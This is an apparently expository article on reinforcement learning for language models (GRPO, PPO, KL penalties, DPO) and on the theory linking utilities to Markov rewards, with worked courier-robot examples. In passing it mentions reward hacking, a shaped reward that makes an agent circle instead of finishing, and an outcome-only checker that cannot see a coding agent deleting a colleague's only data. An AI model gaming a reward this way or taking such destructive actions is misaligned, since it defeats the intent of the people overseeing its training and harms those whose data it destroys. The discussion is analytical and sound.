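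Two algorithms dominate this kind of training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, is an actor–critic method. Its critic, a second network often about as large as the policy, estimates the value of each partial answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the critic with a simpler baseline, the average score of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. This suits reward models well, because comparisons between answers to one prompt determine their scores only up to a constant, which subtracting the group average removes.

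Suppose the prompt is "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve cost?" The model writes four answers, and a checker gives 1 to the only one that ends in £8 and 0 to the other three. GRPO subtracts the mean score, 0.25, from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, 0.433. This gives the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the model's typical answer.

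| Answer | Score | Tokens | Score − mean | Advantage | Advantage ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.087 |
| B | 0 | 10 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.058 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.029 |
| D | 0 | 40 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.014 |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's log-probability has the weight shown in the last column. The update makes every token of A more likely in its context and every token of B, C and D less likely.

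Giving all tokens in an answer the same number follows from the policy-gradient formula. The only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, so the return is the same from every token onward. But this number is a noisy measure of how much each token contributed. If D correctly works out that twelve pens make four groups of three and makes a mistake only in its last line, the update makes the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. Useful steps occur more often in successful answers, so the noise tends to average out over many samples. Because the four advantages sum to zero, an opening token shared by all four answers would keep the same probability if there were no division by length.

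The last column shows a side effect of dividing by length. Each token of D, a long wrong answer, gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of B gets, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player builds a target number from a few given ones. Under GRPO, incorrect answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. Training on correct answers alone produced no such growth. Some researchers had read longer answers as a sign of better reasoning, but at least part of the lengthening seems to come from dividing by length.

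Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If only one is correct, its advantage is 7.9. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards groups that are all right or all wrong.

A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. Han and Hu show that this makes it practically the same as an older leave-one-out method, which compares each answer with the average of the others. For the pen question, leave-one-out gives A an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3. These are the values in the "Score − mean" column multiplied by 4/3, a constant factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

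### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

So far, nothing keeps the model close to where training began. When a policy optimizes a learned score without restraint, its text becomes less coherent, according to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*. Training on human preferences therefore usually replaces the score with

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the model has come to give each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the starting model did. The log ratio is then 9.5. With β at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, a correct answer earns 0.62 instead of 1. (GRPO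 itself puts the penalty directly into the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages.)

The penalty changes what an optimal policy looks like. For each prompt, the best policy is

π∗(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(R(x, y)/β)

If the starting model gets the pen question right a quarter of the time and β is 0.5, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability goes from 0.25 to 0.71. At β = 0.04 the factor is e²⁵, and wrong answers have almost no probability. In both cases, any two correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. The optimal policy is therefore random, whereas an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

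The difference arises because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities, while a Markov reward may depend only on the transition. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) splits the penalty into two parts. The part β log π_ref is a proper reward for each token, since the starting model never changes. The rest, a bonus for keeping the policy random, lies outside the MDP's reward function.

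Papers differ on whether to keep the penalty when a checker supplies the score. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it to guard against reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well. When Samineni and colleagues removed it from GRPO, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in three comparisons and rose by 4.7 points in a fourth.

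### Whether the training needs an MDP

Researchers agree that the token-level MDP is a correct description. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it exact because the text so far determines everything relevant to the next step. Researchers disagree about whether it adds anything to the bandit description.

One reason for doubt is that the states form a tree. Each partial answer can be reached only from the same text without its last token, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Temporal-difference learning therefore loses the advantage that Cheikhi and Russo found it has when trajectories meet. A value network can still generalize between similar texts, but it has to learn which similarities matter.

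Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether modelling partial answers helps. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to be helpful and harmless in dialogue, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference answers. On summaries, REINFORCE on whole answers, with a running average as its baseline, won 70.7% of comparisons, and a token-level policy gradient with a learned baseline won 70.4%. On dialogue, the whole-answer method won 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. The whole-answer method thus did slightly better each time, and it is simpler because it needs no second network. PPO did worse in all three settings.

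In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni and colleagues argue that two modelling assumptions make GRPO amount to a form of supervised fine-tuning. The assumptions are that a state is only the sequence of past actions and that all tokens share one final score. This fine-tuning samples answers from the current model, sorts them with the checker, then raises the probability of the right ones and lowers that of the wrong ones. The researchers compared it with GRPO on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

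| Model and task | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1% | 91.5% | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% |

Most of the scores in the first two columns are close, which supports the bandit view more strongly than it supports the paper's title. Raising the probability of a model's own correct answers and lowering that of its incorrect ones is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, so the comparison is between two policy-gradient methods that weight answers differently. Even so, GRPO's weighting scored 5.5 points higher on Countdown with the larger model. The source of the answers also matters. *DeepSeekMath* found that fine-tuning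 on correct answers from the current model eventually did much better than fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues make the opposing case. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it as a bandit method. Rafailov and colleagues rederived it in the token-level MDP and showed that the model's outputs act as action values for some reward function, which satisfy a version of the Bellman equation. For an optimal policy,

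β log [π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

The right-hand side measures how much token a improves or damages the answer's prospects. Feedback on whole answers can therefore yield a score for every token. In one example, two details in a correct summary of a post about a job offer were changed: the salary went from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors.

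That is a handful of hand-picked examples, which the authors present as an early sign. A second experiment tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers while the model writes. Keeping five raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model by 10–15% on 256 test prompts. With more than five, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell. The bandit formulation has no partial answers, so it cannot represent such a search or a score for an unfinished argument. Nor can it represent training that rewards each step of a solution, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried. In that training, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so the tokens in one answer no longer all have the same advantage.

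The choice of formulation also matters when the answers come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, which is common because training systems generate a large batch of answers and then make several updates from it. The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a whole answer, this ratio is a product over tokens, so if each token has become 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of about 21,000 and outweighs the rest of the batch. Ratios for single tokens stay near 1, but Han and Hu explain that these ratios correct only the choice of token and not how often the model reaches each partial text. Using them gives the gradient of a substitute objective that is reliable only while the outdated copy is close to the current model.

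In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) blamed single-token ratios for training runs at Alibaba that collapsed beyond recovery. They argue that optimization should work on whole answers because the reward is given to whole answers. Their method uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios (1.01 in the example above), which is stable but no longer the exact correction. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model more efficiently than GRPO, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models. Zheng and colleagues also kept a token-level variant for multi-turn training, where different parts of an episode may need different advantages.

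The reduction to a bandit fails once the model uses tools. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats single-turn tasks as contextual bandits and multi-turn tasks as standard MDPs with real transitions. A model could in principle fix its best answer to the pen question in advance, token for token, but a coding agent cannot do this with its commands, because the right second command depends on what the first one prints. Training can still give one score to the entire run, since a policy gradient does not require the transition probabilities. But a bandit formulation has only one decision, so it cannot represent the value of a diagnostic command, which is worth running only because it improves later decisions.

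### What a reward on the final text can depend on

*Hista and Numca* (2026) writes the token-level reward as a function of the terminal state alone, which makes it a final-state utility. But the terminal state is the complete text, which, unlike the courier's state Delivered, always records the path taken to reach it. The reward can therefore depend on the path as freely as any trajectory utility over that text. For example, it can penalize a false step that a later line corrects, or favour answers that state their assumptions first.

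Checkers rarely use this freedom. In the MDP that Samineni and colleagues describe, the reward is 1 if the end of the text contains the correct solution and 0 otherwise, so a correct solution gets the same reward whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

The record also contains only text. Suppose the coding agent empties a folder with a command that prints nothing. The transcript is the same whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of a colleague's data, so any reward computed from the transcript is also the same. A checker that inspects the machine can distinguish the two cases, but only if it checks that folder or something that depended on it. A test suite for the bug the agent was asked to fix would probably check neither.

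## From a utility over outcomes to a reward for each transition

In expected utility theory, an agent can value a trajectory in any way, while in an MDP the value of a trajectory is built from rewards for individual transitions. In his reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton conjectured in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step.

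Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is trivially true if a goal is just a policy that picks one action in each state. The designer can reward that action with +1 and every other action with −1, which for the courier means +1 for the path and −1 for the garden. But the designer must then already know the right action in every state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object that this leaves the agent little to compute, since it only has to carry out the policy that defines its goal. Both teams therefore treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries of trajectories, which ranks bad behaviour as well as good. The hypothesis then becomes a mathematical question about which of these preferences a sum of rewards can represent.

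### Adding axioms to expected utility

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add progressively stronger conditions to the vNM axioms. The stronger the condition, the more preferences it excludes and the simpler the utility function.

To show the differences, the example needs some history before the courier chooses its route. Suppose the robot now starts in a state called Loading, where it collects the parcel from a conveyor belt before moving to Depot. If the belt jams, the robot stays at Loading for another step and its run is late. Depot is the same state whether or not the belt jammed. We leave out discounting for now, so a path run has a return of 10 however often the robot rings, and a garden run has a return of 6.

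The vNM axioms alone allow any utility function over trajectories. For example, the delivery company might want the robot to trample the flowers only if it is already late. Assigning 10 to an on-time path run, 3 to a late path run and 6 to any garden run has this effect. The robot then has to remember at Depot whether the belt jammed.

The memorylessness axiom excludes such preferences. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in s, and let τ·L mean that τ happens first and L follows. The axiom is

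τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". The past may not change which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find this reasonable in a Markov environment, where the present state already contains everything relevant to predicting the future. It is still a separate assumption. The courier's environment is Markov whether or not the company cares about jams.

Preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness exactly when they have a utility of the form

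u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

Here t is a transition, τ is whatever follows it, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything after t. The empty trajectory has utility 0. The proof uses the fact that two vNM utilities for the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation. For a fixed t, u(L) and u(t·L) both rank the lotteries L that can follow t, and memorylessness makes the two rankings identical, so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L). Conversely, if this equation holds, placing t before two lotteries applies the same positive affine transformation to both utilities, which preserves their order.

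Suppose the company gives half weight to everything that happens after a jam. Then m is 0.5 for the jam, and a late run is worth 5 by the path and 3 through the garden. The path is still better, so the robot doesn't need to remember the jam. In general, the utility of a whole run is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility of what is still to come, so maximizing the utility of what is still to come also maximizes the utility of the whole run. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this to prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value. The Bellman equations also hold with m(t) in place of γ. The ordinary discounted return is the special case in which m(t) equals γ for every transition.

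### From multipliers to a plain sum

After a jam, the path still ranks above the garden, but its lead falls from 4 points to 2. The smaller lead can change the robot's choice in a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot is scored on the route it chooses or on an unrelated run, and the unrelated run is worth 3 points less if the robot chooses the path. When the robot is on time, it should choose the path, because the lead of 4 outweighs the 3 points. After a jam the lead is only 2, so it should choose the garden.

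The additivity axiom forbids this reversal. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, any lotteries L and M that start there, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

The past may no longer change how much better one future is than another. Under this axiom every multiplier can be 1, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards:

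u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

To see why, take a lottery that gives τ or the empty trajectory ε with equal probability. It is exactly as good as itself, which we can write as ½τ + ½ε ∼ ½ε + ½τ. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first term on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½τ

The formula for memoryless preferences gives the left side a utility of ½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] and the right side a utility of ½r(t) + ½u(τ). These are equal only if m(t) = 1 or u(τ) = 0. If u(τ) is 0 for everything that can follow t, the multiplier has no effect, so we can set it to 1 in that case too.

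With a plain sum, a jam might subtract 2 points, so late runs are worth 8 and 4, and the gap between the routes stays at 4. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that additivity is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences instead. If some parts of a trajectory are fixed and others are still open, an additive agent can optimize each open part separately and ignore the fixed parts.

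Discounting violates additivity, since each step of delay at γ = 0.9 shrinks the gap between two futures by 10%. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh still get a plain sum for discounted problems because they treat the discount as a chance of termination in the environment, so the preferences themselves can be additive.

### When only the final state matters

Path-obliviousness is stronger still. It allows us to replace L and M with any lotteries that lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, even from a different starting state, without changing the comparison. The utility then has the form

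u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start)

where φ assigns one number, called a potential, to each state. The proof starts from the fact that path-obliviousness implies additivity, so u is a sum of rewards. Pick a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every other state, and let φ(s) be the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s. It doesn't matter which one, because the axiom makes all trajectories with the same start and end equally good. Adding a trajectory from s to s′ raises the total from φ(s) to φ(s′), so that trajectory has utility φ(s′) − φ(s).

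All the courier's runs start at Loading, so it ranks them by φ(end) alone. This is a utility over final states, so the route makes no difference. The designer can still assign a reward of −4 to trampling the flowers, but φ(Garden) is then 4 lower than φ(Depot), and the reward for delivery from Garden has to be 14, which cancels the penalty. The rewards around any loop also sum to zero, so jams and failed rings don't change the total.

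| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility | On time, path | On time, garden | Late, path | Late, garden | Numbers to specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any u(τ) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6 | One per trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Two per transition |
| Additivity | Sum of r(t) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | One per state |

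The courier can ring any number of times, so it has infinitely many possible trajectories, but there are only five states and seven transitions up to the moment of delivery. A designer can specify a sum of rewards by listing seven numbers, one for each transition, but that list cannot encode the rule "trample only if already late".

Which condition a preference meets depends on how we define the states. If we split Depot into "Depot, on time" and "Depot, late", the company's wish becomes additive. Taking the path from "Depot, late" gets a reward of −7, entering the garden gets −4 from either state, and the totals match the first row of the table. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general recipe for making preferences memoryless. It merges two histories into one state if they end in the same place and the preferences rank all future policies the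 same way after both. The recipe always works, but it can turn finitely many states into infinitely many.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues drop the assumption that anyone has a good description of the state. Their histories are sequences of observations and actions, and the preferences make no reference to the environment. Without a Markov state, the vNM axioms alone are enough for a reward of some kind. If h is the history so far and t the next transition, let

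r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Each reward is the change in utility from the new transition. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. Suppose the company wants the robot to trample only when late and gives every unfinished run a utility of 0. A successful ring at the end of the path then earns 10 if the run is on time and 3 if it is late. The reward hypothesis is trivially true for rewards of this kind, but computing them requires a complete memory of the run.

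A Markov reward needs a further axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

This looks complicated because it expresses a statement about amounts using only preferences between lotteries. In terms of utility, it is

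u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the transition t before each of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), whichever futures they are. For example, suppose γ(t) = 1 and the agent will experience one of two histories with equal probability. If t has to come before one of them, the axiom requires the agent not to care which one, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

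The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if they have a utility with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To prove the theorem, we set u(ε) = 0 and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the one-step history t. Replacing A with h and B with the empty history ε in the equation for the gap gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula in the theorem. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, because r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A).

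Temporal γ-Indifference is also related to two conditions from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. It is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) must always be 1.

Letting the discount vary by transition also lets one formula describe different kinds of task, an idea that Bowling and colleagues take from Martha White's 2017 work. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A value of 1 gives a total or average reward, and a value of 0 ends an episode, since nothing afterwards counts. Designers normally choose the discount factor, but in the theorem the preferences determine it. Suppose one jam has a utility of −2 and two jams in a row have a utility of −3.8. The second jam adds −1.8, which is 0.9 times the utility of the first, so the discount for a jam is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers all the rewards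 and discounts in this way from comparisons between lotteries over histories of at most two steps.

Comparing policies that never stop requires one more assumption. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. A policy can therefore trail for a long time and still count as better if it eventually pulls ahead permanently. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several.

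The preferences may also belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does. The delivery company might have a camera on the flower bed, while the robot cannot tell flowers from grass. If the company's preferences over its own observations satisfy the axioms, the company can compute the reward, apply the discount and send the result to the robot. The reward is Markov with respect to what the company observes, but to the robot it may seem to depend on hidden history.

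### Why one discount factor is not always enough

Most MDPs use the same discount factor everywhere. Pitis shows with a small example that this rules out preferences with nothing obviously irrational about them. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can drop down one level at a time but can never climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Starting path | Behaviour | Utility |
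|---|---|---|
| High | Stay forever | 50 |
| High | Drop at every step until on the low path | 70 |
| High | Wait one step, then do the same | 60 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle | Drop to the low path at once | 80 |
| Middle | Wait one step, then drop | 70 |
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |

In an MDP with one state per path and a fixed γ, these numbers determine the reward for a single step along each path. Waiting one step on the high path and then descending is worth 60, and descending immediately is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 70γ. Similarly, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is higher by 10(1 − γ) per step, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever must therefore be better than staying on the high path forever, although Pitis assigns a utility of 0 to the middle path and 50 to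 the high path. At γ = 0.9, the MDP gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path.

Discounts that depend on the state and action remove the conflict. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step before descending is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 fit the middle path.

Pitis derives such discounts from seven axioms, the first four of which are a version of the vNM axioms. The preferences are over pairs of a state and a policy, because a finished trajectory doesn't show the risks the agent took. The axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps, provided the distant future still counts for less and less in the long run. Suppose the discount on the high path is 1.2, and an agent that tries to stay there slips to the middle half the time. A future on the high path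 then has an effective weight of 0.6 per step, so the utility of trying to stay there is finite, at 182.5. Bowling and colleagues restrict discounts to at most 1, so their theorem doesn't cover this case.

An ordinary MDP can still represent the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives each state and action its correct value under optimal play:

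R(s, a) = U∗(s, a) − γE[U∗(s′)]

where U∗ is the utility of acting optimally. An agent that finds the optimal policy of this MDP does exactly what the original preferences recommend. But the MDP may rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as it does with staying on the high and middle paths. That matters in practice because an agent may never find the optimal policy. If learning can reach only two imperfect policies, an MDP with the correct optimum can still favour the worse of the two. Work on discounts that vary by state continues, for instance in *AdaGamma* (2026).

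### Reward shaping

The theorems above imply that preferences over all trajectories determine r up to multiplication by a positive constant. But many more changes to r are possible if only the optimal policy has to stay the same. Designers use this freedom in reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster.

Careless shaping can change the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

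The courier can fail in the same way. We return to the version that starts at Depot with γ = 0.9, and allow the robot to walk back from Path to Depot with a reward of 0. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from Depot to Path, delivering by the path is worth 3 + 8.18 = 11.18, but walking back and forth forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.79, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that are not differences of potentials. Their solution is to choose a potential Φ(s) for each state and add

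F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. If Φ is 5 at Path and 0 everywhere else, the courier's rewards change as follows. The rewards for the garden route stay the same.

| Transition | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to Path | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| Path to Depot | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −5 |
| Path to Path (failed ring) | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| Path to Delivered | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | 5 |

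The robot still gets a reward for setting out, but it loses that reward when it turns back. A trip to Path and back now earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. The value of Path falls from 9.09 to 4.09, but taking the path from Depot is still worth 8.18.

Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 at the terminal state, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. In a run without an end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Klassen notes that it preserves near-optimal policies for this reason as well as optimal ones.

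Differences of potentials can express any final-state utility, but shaping doesn't change the goal because it fixes the potential at 0 for every ending. A final-state utility gives different endings different potentials. Suppose there is no discounting and the courier can also end its run by returning the parcel to the sender. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at Delivered and 20 at Returned, the potential differences add 20 to every run that ends in a return. The robot will then return parcels, since delivery brings a reward of at most 10.

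Shaping can change how an unfinished run that stops at Path ranks against one that stops at Depot, so it doesn't contradict the uniqueness of r. An agent choosing between complete runs from a given start never has to make that comparison.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling all rewards, adding a difference of potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. A designer who knows the environment can make other changes without altering the optimal policy. For example, raising the courier's penalty for trampling the flowers from 4 to 40 is not potential-based shaping, but the robot takes the path either way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function preserve optimal policies and other quantities derived from the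 reward function.

The most helpful potential is the optimal value function, because every state then has an optimal value of 0 and the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. Designers do not know this function in advance, so they estimate it. In a grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with Φ(s) added to its initial action values.

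### Converting between utilities and rewards

Armstrong asked in *Utility versus Reward function* whether utilities and rewards are different things. In his setup, a reward can depend on the agent's whole history, and a utility is a function of worlds, where a world includes everything the agent has done and observed.

If the agent knows how many steps it will take, utilities and rewards are equivalent. Adding up the rewards along each world's history gives its utility. To turn a utility into rewards, we can choose any reference policy and reward each step by how much it changes the expected utility, assuming the agent follows the reference policy from then on. Suppose the courier is at Depot, the path has utility 10 and the garden 6, there is no discounting, and the reference policy is "always take the path". The expected utility at Depot is then 10. Entering the garden lowers it to 6, so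 that step gets a reward of −4, and every other step gets 0. The rewards total 0 for the path and −4 for the garden, each 10 less than the original utility, so the courier's decisions don't change.

With no limit on the number of steps, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every bounded, discounted reward function corresponds to a bounded utility, but the conversion from utility to reward can fail. Suppose the courier makes deliveries forever, and the utility is 1 if it never enters the garden and 0 if it ever does. If the reference policy enters the garden at every opportunity, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the courier has no incentive to stay out. This failure depends on the reference policy. With "always take the path", the same method gives a penalty for the first visit to the garden. But if the courier discounts future rewards, the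 penalty has to grow over time to offset the discount. At γ = 0.9, a first visit after 100 steps needs a penalty about 38,000 times as large as one at the start, so the rewards are unbounded even though the utility is bounded.

Armstrong adds that the equivalence requires exact expected values, which no real agent can compute. In practice, a utility is more convenient when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward is more convenient when they know which local moves are good.

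A sum of rewards is therefore a trajectory utility whose structure makes it easy to write down and optimize. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and the preference relation they express to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. On this view, potential-based shaping rephrases a reward function without changing its meaning.

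A comment on Armstrong's post gives an example where the difference between final states and trajectories matters. Suppose one world contains happier people than another, but the only way to get there is to kill everyone in the less happy world and replace them. An agent whose utility depends only on which people exist at the end would make the switch. A reward for transitions can penalize the killing itself, but a reply to the comment points out that a utility function can too if it depends on the entire history of states.

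## Goals that a Markov reward cannot express

The theorems above start from axioms about preferences and arrive at a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started instead from the tasks a designer might have in mind and asked whether some Markov reward conveys each of them to a learning agent. They assumed a finite environment that the designer knows, a fixed discount factor, and policies that pick one definite action in each state. They considered three kinds of task:

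- Acceptable policies: the designer names a set of policies. All of them must be optimal, and every other policy must be worse.
- An ordering of policies: the designer ranks policies from best to worst and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories: the designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, and an ordering over trajectories can each describe a task in more detail than a goal state does. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes cases no Markov reward can express.

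### Two policies that no reward can single out

The proof needs only two states and two actions. Suppose the courier alternates between two houses forever, regardless of its actions, and plays chime 1 or chime 2 on each visit. The company wants different chimes at the two houses, so that neighbours can hear whose parcel has come, but it doesn't care which house gets which chime. Two of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable.

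Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two chimes at the first house, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards at the second. A policy that plays chime i at the first house and chime j at the second has the return

V(i, j) = (aᵢ + γbⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies gives the same total as adding up the other two:

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, because each sum contains every reward exactly once. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. The same argument covers orderings of two-step trajectories.

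Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor would not help. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both chimes are optimal at each house. An agent that takes any optimal action in each state is optimal, so every combination of chimes is optimal, including the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

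A weaker requirement lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. With two houses and two chimes, there are 15 non-empty sets of policies. A Markov reward can express nine of them under the strict requirement and 13 under the weaker one. "Anything except chime 2 at both houses" can be expressed only under the weaker requirement, with a reward of 1 for chime 1. The two sets that cannot be expressed under either requirement are "different chimes at the two houses" and "the same chime at both houses".

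Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of the Temporal γ-Indifference axiom. Under this axiom, an earlier transition can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse which one is better. The chime goal requires such a reversal, because chime 2 is better at the second house after chime 1 at the first, and chime 1 is better after chime 2.

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the original courier always takes the path, and the company accepts only the policy that would also deliver from Garden, not the one that would wait there. Neither policy ever visits Garden, so both have the same return from Depot under every reward. Bowling and colleagues reply that such a task ranks one policy above another with identical results, whereas their framework treats policies that produce the same histories as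 equally good.

That reply seems right for a fixed environment. A company that cares what the robot would do in the garden presumably thinks the robot could end up there. If the robot starts in Garden in even 1% of runs, a penalty for waiting there distinguishes the two policies.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Given an environment and a task, Abel and colleagues can compute a suitable reward or establish that there is none. The method depends on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards:

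V^π = Σ ρ^π(s, a) r(s, a)

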